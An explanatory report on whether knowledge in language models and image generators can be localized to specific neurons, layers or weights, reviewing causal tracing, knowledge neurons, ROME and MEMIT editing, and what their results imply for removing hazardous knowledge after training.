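# Does knowledge become harder to localize as generative models grow, and what would that mean for safety by editing?

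## What does it mean for knowledge to be in one place in a model?

Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which parts of a trained neural network a given piece of knowledge depends on. The generative models in this report are large language models, which produce text, and image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. These models acquire knowledge through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. After training, those numbers lead a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers disagree about how few of the numbers such a fact depends on, and about whether knowledge becomes more concentrated or more spread out as models grow.

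This disagreement matters in practice to a developer who wants to delete a model's ability to help with biological weapons but keep its ability to help with ordinary biology. If the hazardous knowledge is in a small part of the model that does little else, the developer can remove that part, but if it is spread throughout the model and uses the same components as harmless biology, removing it will damage other abilities. Developers can also leave hazardous texts out of the training data, but Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that good labels are expensive at scale, that harmful passages often appear in harmless documents, and that many concepts have both good and bad uses. So developers also try to remove knowledge after training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such methods can make a model substantially safer but also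 remove some legitimate uses, and robust removal has so far been hard to achieve, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

### The parts of a model

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a given input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher can read or overwrite activations during a run without changing the model itself, so deleting knowledge permanently requires changing the weights.

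Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. In the *Pythia* family of research models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), each vector has 512 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it back in. Attention layers move information between token positions, for example from "Tower" to the end of the sentence. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined, and most research on stored facts has concentrated on them.

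Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, write the feed-forward layer as

MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_upᵀ · x)

where x is the running state, the two W's are weight matrices, and f is a simple function that, roughly, lets positive numbers through and cuts off negative ones. Multiplied out, this is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here kᵢ (the "key") is the direction neuron i responds to, f(kᵢ · x) is its activation, and vᵢ (the "value") is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the running state in proportion to that activation.

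Gurnee and colleagues use the Eiffel Tower to show how such a unit could store a fact. Suppose the running state contains one direction for "Eiffel" and another for "Tower", each at strength 1. A neuron whose key is the sum of the two receives 2 when both words are present and 1 when only one is. If it fires only when its input exceeds a threshold of 1, it fires only for the pair, and its value vector can then add a direction that stands for "in Paris". In this idealized case, the fact is stored in one neuron in one layer. But one can also read the same equation as treating the whole pattern of activations in a layer as the key, which the matrix W_down turns into a value. On that reading, the fact is stored in the matrix as a whole rather than in any particular neuron.

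The superposition hypothesis gives another reason to doubt the one-neuron picture. It proposes that a network represents more features (recognizable properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Part of Gurnee and colleagues' argument for it is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about five million neurons but probably holds information about more people than that, in addition to everything else it represents. They also found a likely instance in three neurons in one layer. Each fires for many unrelated word pairs, but their summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. If the hypothesis is right, knowledge that looks scattered over many neurons may still lie along a single direction, and switching off one neuron disturbs every feature that shares it.

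A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The component that removes the noise is called the denoiser. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoiser bring those vectors into the image. Knowledge of Van Gogh's style, for example, could therefore be in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the denoiser. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) describes how this layout has changed. In older models, every cross-attention layer receives the same fixed encoding of the prompt, and a standard way to test what a layer does is to swap the encoding it receives. Some newer models use joint attention, in which the text vectors pass through the denoiser alongside the image and each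 layer alters them. What a layer receives then depends on all the layers before it, so swapping the original encoding at one layer doesn't work, and researchers have to swap the altered vectors instead.

### Three meanings of "localized"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes localization as finding the components where knowledge is "most decodable or most causally influential". Those are two different properties, and the developer who wants to delete something needs a third:

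- *Representational localization*: a small set of units is enough to read the knowledge out. The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations.
- *Causal localization*: intervening on a small set of units changes whether the model expresses the knowledge. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches off part of the model or replaces its activity.
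- *Editable localization*: changing a small region of the weights changes the knowledge and leaves the rest intact.

The Eiffel Tower can show how each might hold without the other two. A probe may be able to detect from one neuron that the text concerns something in Paris, even if the model doesn't use that neuron. Switching the neuron off or rewriting its weights would then leave the answer unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with facts about people. Single neurons tracked a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, but ablating individual neurons had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those properties. They suggest that either the model had computed the fact earlier and the neurons merely responded to it, or other neurons did the same job. Deleting the fact may take an edit at just one other place in the model if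 the first explanation is right, but it would take edits at several places if the second is.

Suppose a component signals that the prompt is asking for a location. Switching it off stops the model from answering "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, so a small intervention controls whether the fact comes out. But the component's activity is the same for the Eiffel Tower, the Space Needle and the Brandenburg Gate. No probe could therefore read "Paris" from it, and no edit to it could change where the model places the Eiffel Tower without disrupting its answers to every other question about location. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns more generally that a part of the model can strongly affect the answer and still account for little of how the model arrives at it.

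A causal claim about where knowledge is can also mean either that a set of components is enough to produce an answer or that the model can't produce the answer without it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for minimal sets of layers that a name must pass through before the model can answer a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In two language models with about eight billion parameters each, the sets mostly contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts had at least one alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the network, that also produced the answer. Each set is enough to produce the answer and would fail if any of its layers were removed, but the model can usually answer by using another set instead.

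Editable localization can hold when both of the others fail. For example, the Eiffel Tower fact could be spread over a dozen layers, so that no small group of neurons reveals it and no small group is indispensable. An editor may still be able to change one weight matrix so that "Eiffel Tower" pushes the model towards "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh everything else, while leaving other facts unchanged. That would prove that the matrix can control the answer, but not that the old fact was ever stored there or that it has been erased.

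Benz and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, to change its completion of "Elon Musk was born in" from South Africa to Germany. Causal tracing, which corrupts an input and restores internal states one at a time to see which bring the answer back, had pointed to layer 7, and an edit there gave similar results. In the unedited model, the first hint of South Africa appeared among the ten most likely next tokens at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" led the list by layer 24, which suggests that the new answer took a different route from the old one. This is a single fact in an old model, so it illustrates that an edit could work this way but provides little evidence of how often edits do.

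More systematic evidence suggests that causal and editable localization sometimes coincide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, causal tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked in layers where the causal scores had dropped. Other localization techniques agreed with causal tracing on Dream, so the low correlation is probably not due to a flaw in causal tracing.

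All three notions also leave open what counts as "the fact". When Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings, they got three layers:

- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" led to layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" led to layer 20.

*KLoB* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that locate knowledge in a model, includes consistency across wordings as one of its tests. But it derives this test from the assumption that facts are stored in a small part of the parameters. When a method fails, either the method is poor or the assumption is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which. At a minimum, a localization claim has to state which questions are taken to represent the fact.

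### Budgets: how small is small?

Knowledge is localized if it sits in a small part of a model, and a budget sets how small that part must be. The budget is the maximum number of units (neurons, layers or weights), given as a count or as a share of the model. The same knowledge can count as localized under one budget but not under another. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female soccer players. A model might well represent it with three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "soccer". A probe would then do well with three neurons but badly with only one.

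Image generators show the same dependence. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the blocks of the image generator PixArt-α by how much each contributed to a painter's style, then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt to see whether the style survived. Changing the prompt for four blocks was enough to suppress the style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh around twelve. If knowledge must fit in four blocks to count as localized, PixArt-α localizes the style of most of these painters, but not Van Gogh's.

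A probe that can use many neurons may detect something other than the intended concept. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that mark a statement as false. Probes using only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that by then the probe was detecting a general signal that a statement's ending was unexpected, rather than falsehood itself.

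When models differ in size, the number of neurons a fact needs and the share of neurons it needs can give opposite answers about whether it is more localized. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters has about 12,000 neurons, and the one with 6.9 billion has about 524,000. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fact needs 40 neurons in the small model and 200 in the large one. By count, the fact is five times more spread out in the large model. By share, it is almost nine times more concentrated, because it has gone from 0.33% of the neurons to 0.04%. The two measures would disagree in this way for any figure between 40 and roughly 1,750 neurons in the large model.

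The count matters to a researcher who has to identify and check every neuron, while the share is more useful to a developer who worries about how much of the model an edit will disturb. Neither number measures the damage from an edit, which depends on what else the 200 neurons do.

Real measurements show the same thing on a smaller scale. Staniszewski and colleagues tested which attention layers determine the words that appear in a generated image. While a model was generating a sign with one word on it, they replaced the text inputs of a single attention layer with those from a prompt for a different word, then used text-recognition software to check which word appeared. The table gives their results for three image generators, with the share of layers calculated from their counts.

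| Model | Attention layers found | Share of those layers | Parameters in them | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3 of 70 | 4.3% | 15.7 million | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 4.5% | 8.9 million | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 4.2% | 4.7 million | 0.23% |

The knowledge is spread across three times as many layers in Stable Diffusion XL as in Stable Diffusion 3 or DeepFloyd IF, but the share of layers is nearly the same in all three. The knowledge takes up nearly twice as many parameters in DeepFloyd IF as in Stable Diffusion 3, but a slightly smaller share of the total. The experiment tested only the text inputs to attention layers, so these tiny percentages describe where the choice of word enters the image. The model presumably needs much more than that to draw letters at all.

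Developers can sometimes choose how much of a model to set aside for particular knowledge. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block, about 3% of each, for the knowledge they planned to remove.

### A number for concentration

A budget draws a line between units that count and units that don't, and the line is somewhat arbitrary. A measure that takes in all the effects at once avoids this. One such measure is the participation ratio. Let a₁, a₂, … be non-negative effects, for instance how far the probability of "Paris" falls when a researcher ablates each neuron in turn. Then

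PR = (Σa)² / Σa²

The ratio gives the effective number of units, so it is 1 if a single neuron has all the effect and n if n neurons have equal effects.

For example, the effects of five neurons might be 7, 1, 1, 1, 0 for one fact and 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 for another. Both lists add up to 10, so the squared total is 100. The squares sum to 52 for the first fact and 22 for the second, which gives ratios of 100/52, or about 1.9, and 100/22, or about 4.5. The first fact behaves as if it depended on two neurons, and the second as if it depended on four or five. Adding neurons with no effect doesn't change the ratio, so it measures localization by count. Dividing it by the total number of neurons turns it into a measure by share, so using the ratio still requires choosing between count and share.

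The ratio gives little weight to a long tail of small effects. If one neuron has an effect of 10 and a thousand others have 0.01 each, the ratio is about 4, although the thousand account for half of the total effect and covering 90% of the total takes 801 neurons. Redundancy is a worse problem: if two neurons can each supply the answer alone, ablating either one changes nothing, so both effects are zero and the ratio is 0/0. The ratio also depends on how the effects are measured, and probe scores and ablation effects for the same fact may give quite different values.

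### Size and what changes with it

Here, "scale" means the number of parameters. The word can also refer to the amount of training data or the computing power used for training, and in casual use it often means "newer". The effect of parameter count is hard to isolate because developers rarely change it alone.

Among language models, the Pythia family comes closest to varying only in size. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them saw the same data in the same order. But their shapes also differ. The model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers and a running state of 1,024 numbers, while the next size up, with a billion parameters, has only 16 layers and a running state of 2,048. A study that counts layers could find knowledge more concentrated in the larger model only because it has fewer layers. The amount of data per parameter differs too. Every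 model trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 4,300 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. A comparison across sizes can hold constant the total data or the data per parameter, but not both.

Larger models also tend to store more facts. Ju and colleagues built their benchmark only from facts that their reference model could complete. A comparison across sizes needs to use only facts that every model can complete. Otherwise, the large model's average will include obscure facts that the small one never learned.

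Architecture also affects how localized knowledge is, separately from size. Zarei and colleagues applied one method to several transformer-based image generators and found knowledge concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA but more diffuse in PixArt-α. Among the models in the table above, Stable Diffusion XL gave the most scattered responses. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has far more cross-attention layers and is the worst of the three at rendering text. Their figures imply that it has about 2.6 billion parameters, fewer than DeepFloyd IF's 4.2 billion. Stable Diffusion 3, the successor to Stable Diffusion XL, replaced the convolutional denoiser with a transformer and cross-attention with joint attention. The version they tested comes out at about 2 billion parameters, which makes it smaller than its predecessor.

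## How do researchers locate a fact in a language model, and does editing confirm the location?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find where a language model stores a fact and to check that location by editing the fact there. The researchers searched for the location with causal tracing and edited the fact with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME did well on their tests, which they took as evidence that they had found the right place. Later experiments have mostly undermined that inference, even though editing methods have kept improving.

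### Causal tracing on one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt in three ways and records the probability of "Seattle" each time:

1. In the clean run, the researcher enters the prompt normally and saves every hidden state, meaning the vector at each token position after each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model loses most of the information about which building the prompt names, so it usually gets the answer wrong.
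3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the state at one token position and one layer with the saved clean state. The later layers then compute as usual. The researcher repeats this step for every position and layer.

The total effect is the probability in the clean run minus the probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability when that state alone is restored, minus the probability in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of this prompt in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state brought the probability back up to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

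A large indirect effect shows that restoring a state is enough to bring the answer back, but the model may not need that state. Restoring states one at a time can also miss information that several layers hold jointly. Researchers therefore often restore a window of adjacent layers (Hase and colleagues used five), which locates the fact only to a range of layers.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large indirect effects, as expected just before the model outputs its answer. They also found an unexpected second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle"), where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to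 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a lower-layer state but held the feed-forward layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, so those layers had been acting through the feed-forward layers above them. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs did not produce the same loss. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

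### Rewriting a fact with ROME

ROME treats the matrix W_down (W for short) as a key-value memory, with the layer's whole pattern of activations as the key. If the columns of K are the keys already in use and the columns of V are their values, then WK ≈ V. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris then takes three steps.

First, the editor runs the model on "Space Needle" after a number of short random texts and averages the activations at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k\*. Second, the editor searches for an output vector, v\*, that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were before. Third, the editor changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

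Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the edited one. C = KKᵀ records which directions keys usually take, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Λ is the difference between the desired value v\* and the layer's current output Wk\*, divided by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. With this divisor, multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. That product is small when k has little in common with k\*, and C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that are common in ordinary text. The update is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column times a single row.

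To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. They used a lenient standard, counting an edit as a success if the false answer became more probable than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on all but a handful of edits and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Results were similar in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false answers, but in GPT-J it left only 10.3% of the neighboring facts intact. ROME generalized best when it edited middle layers at the last token of the subject, which matched the average causal trace.

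Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool and noted that its edits work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Knowledge neurons and the wording of the question

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already made the more precise claim that a handful of individual neurons express a given fact. They worked with BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks and has about 37,000 feed-forward neurons. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept only the neurons that scored high for most wordings of a question, which left an average of 4.1 per fact. Switching these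 neurons off cut the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.

These neurons do affect the answer, but it kept about 71% of its probability without them. The figure of four resulted from a choice by Dai and colleagues, who adjusted the sharing threshold until the average fell between two and five. The sharing rule also excluded neurons that mattered for only one wording, on the assumption that they were unrelated to the fact itself.

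Chen, Cao and colleagues tested that assumption in *Knowledge Localization* (2024). For each fact, they found the neurons for several wordings and calculated the share of neurons that appeared for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold. Under all three methods they used to find neurons, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. The percentages depend on the threshold, and the models differ in much more than size. But even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 8B had an average overlap of less than 20%, compared with 3% for the inconsistent ones.

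Low overlap could mean that the methods are bad at finding neurons, so Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons and looked at what the model lost. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means general damage.

| Neurons erased | Type of fact | Erasure score, original wording | Erasure score, other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
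|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Those for one wording | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all wordings | Consistent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Those for all wordings | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, the neurons found for one wording had a real effect on the model's answers to that wording and almost none on its answers to the others, so the method is unlikely to have picked them at random. Erasing the neurons for every wording affected the other answers too, but it did far more damage to the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues propose that these neurons are specific to the question rather than to the fact, and that attention selects among them according to the wording.

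Causal tracing is also sensitive to wording. Benz and colleagues, who traced the Eiffel Tower to three different layers, traced the Space Needle to layer 18 when the prompt used "is located in downtown" but to layer 14 when it was "You can find the Space Needle in downtown".

The same rule can trace to different layers depending on how it is expressed. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examines rules expressed as formulas, descriptions and worked instances. In GPT-J, traces for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, while traces for instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The paper's editing method therefore changes two groups of layers for each rule.

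### Does the trace predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues compared traces and edits on average, across many facts. If a trace shows where a particular fact is, it should also predict which layer to edit for that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored the result as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

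where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit score at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds about 0.1 percentage points.

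The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer's failure. With scores this close to the maximum, there is also little variation for tracing results to predict. But the near-uniform success still counts against the idea that editing confirms a location. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that ROME and its successor usually edit, and the edits still worked.

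Hase and colleagues also tested strengthening the true answer, suppressing it, and making the model produce it when noise was added to the subject, as in causal tracing. They used two fine-tuning methods as well as ROME and its successor MEMIT. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The suppression result matters most for safety because it suggests that tracing is a poor guide even to where a developer should try to suppress a fact.

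### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

A successful edit may outweigh a fact that other layers still store, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. ROME allows this because its search for v\* accepts any vector that makes the model answer "Paris", given what the other layers contribute. If those layers together push the running state five units towards "Seattle", the search might find a vector that pushes it eight units towards "Paris", and the original five units may still be there.

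Hase and colleagues put the hypothesis this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that the layers aren't interchangeable. Still, the hypothesis is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 6 can't show whether the fact was stored at layer 6 or layer 9.

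One remedy is to make an equally good edit somewhere else as a control and see whether it does worse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started from an existing technique that uses probes to find the 16 heads that best separate true from false answers, then shifts those heads' outputs in the "true" direction. Shifting the probed heads worked much better than shifting random ones, which looked like good evidence of localization.

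Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The best edit to the 16 probed heads was about as effective as training the attention output weights across the whole model, but the best edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits matched the full training, and none of those five heads had scored well on the probe. The probed heads had looked special partly because the simple shift came from the same activations as the probe, so it was weak wherever the probe was weak.

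Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so it may be easier to trigger from many places than a single fact, such as the Space Needle's location, would be. The probed heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that facts have no location. It does set the standard that an edit at the proposed site should work better than the best edit elsewhere, and most claims of localization have not met it.

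Tracing has a somewhat better record in newer studies that compare whole layers rather than individual facts. Traces and edits matched closely in one masked diffusion language model and poorly in another (see the previous section). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing traced layers instead of the last three raised one measure of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered the corresponding score for avoiding side effects from 19.8 to 17.4. The last three layers are also an easy baseline to beat. A stronger competitor, described in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), uses gradients to choose layers. Over ten successive edits, it scored 7.9% better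 on average than layers chosen by causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes causal tracing.

Tracing can therefore point to a useful region of a model without showing where a particular fact is. Researchers still call the method "locate-then-edit", but they now choose one set of layers for the whole model. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work and edited layers 4 to 8 of both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B for every fact.

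### Realistic tests

Until recently, most papers on editing reported success rates close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from how the models were tested. A standard test fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and had it predict only the next token, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones. It also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. In one example, an edited model names "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then keeps repeating the name, which the standard test would mark as perfect.

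Yang and colleagues edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, let them write freely, and used another language model to judge the answers. Success in Llama 2 7B averaged 38.5% across six editing methods, compared with about 96% under the old tests. One method scored 1.2%, while ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to stop writing by itself. Some of these failures were right answers followed by repetition or errors, which make an edit less useful but don't show that it was made in the wrong place.

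### Thousands of edits in a row

After 1,000 edits in sequence, Yang and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly in any of the three models they tested. The later methods descend from MEMIT, which handles many edits at once by choosing a change Δ to the original matrix W₀ that minimizes

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, K₀ and V₀ are the old ones to preserve, and the two λ's set the weight of each goal. Liu and colleagues show how this objective covers the whole family of methods. As λ₁ grows without limit, the new facts must fit exactly, as in ROME. The later method AlphaEdit corresponds to letting λ₂ grow without limit, which requires the old pairs to stay exactly as they were.

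Editing causes problems when edits are made one at a time, each building on the last. Liu and colleagues proved that the size of the edited matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if it accounts for them as AlphaEdit does. In Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues derived an update that keeps the growth bounded by giving the same matrix at every step as solving for all the edits together.

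With this update, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited CounterFact prompts after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. Much of the earlier collapse therefore came from the way updates accumulate, and it isn't good evidence that facts are too spread out to edit. Paraphrases remained a weakness, with success at 54.4% after 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000, so most of the shortfall appeared early. On a second dataset, paraphrase success was 84.5%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the kind of fact or the way the test words its questions.

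Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) give a less optimistic account in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. A model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the state by c in a direction whose normal variation is s, the relative disturbance is |c|/s, which can be very large when s is tiny. The researchers found that larger disturbances went with worse results for ROME, but they found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit. They describe the theory as a testable hypothesis, and it doesn't seem to explain the newer methods well.

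### Consequences that don't follow

If an edit has really changed a fact in a model, the model's answers about what follows from that fact should change too. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, but the model still names Rose as Alice's mother. By the family rule in the example, it should now name Carol's spouse. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. On questions that follow logically from the edit, MEMIT scored 19%, AlphaEdit 21% and SUIT, the paper's own method, 26%.

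A consequence of an edited fact may stay stale for two reasons. The edit may have missed the place the model uses to derive the consequence, or the model may have learned the consequence as a separate fact, which even a perfect edit to the first fact would not change. The second explanation fits Alice's mother, whom the model could have learned about directly. It fits less well when the model has to combine two facts to answer.

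To answer "In which country is the city where the Space Needle stands?", a model has to find the city first and then use it to look up the country. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ROME edits in late layers often supply the new city too late for the layers that would look up its country. Repeating the edit in several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, which they report as a 96% increase, implying a starting accuracy of about 16%. The repeated edits were somewhat less precise and made the model's writing less natural.

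The form of the new fact matters as well as its depth. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), models that learned new facts through fine-tuning scored only about 0.3 on questions that used a new fact as the first of two steps. The models could state the new answer but couldn't use it in the second step. Inserting the unedited model's internal representation of the intermediate answer fixed the second step, as long as it was inserted by the middle layers. An editing method based on this idea did better on these questions than the unedited model did on the same chains with its original facts. Location therefore seems to matter more for reasoning with a fact than for repeating it. Hase and colleagues' scores covered only direct questions, so they couldn't have shown this difference.

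Another approach is to edit the related facts as well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps, after editing the main fact together with the other affected facts along each chain. This helps with known consequences, but someone has to list them first.

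Models that reason in writing before they answer make the problem easier to see. Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model with eight billion parameters and found that its written reasoning often drifted back to the old fact, as one would expect if the edit had outweighed the old knowledge without removing it. After a long series of AlphaEdit edits, the model gave the new answer 46% of the time but got only 7.6% of the related inferences right, up from 4.4% before editing. When the researchers instead put the relevant new facts into the prompt and left the weights unchanged, the model gave the new answer 90% of the time and got 45.3% of the inferences right.

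### What editing is still good for

An edit can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. Someone who wants a model to name the new president needs the right answer under many phrasings and little damage elsewhere, and can test for both without knowing where the model stored the old answer. Hase and colleagues also credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better when it edits at that token than at others. Despite their criticism, Ren and colleagues warn against rejecting weight editing entirely, because it adds no delay when the model answers, while looking up facts for the prompt does.

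Some of the best recent results come from choosing where to edit by what works in practice. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, compared different places to fine-tune and went through the edits in repeated passes instead of finishing each one before starting the next. They report making 100,000 edits, and editing models of up to 72 billion parameters, the largest in the editing studies covered here, without loss of general abilities. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) extends editing to models of 20 to 35 billion parameters that send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, so the editing method must also account for which blocks a fact passes through.

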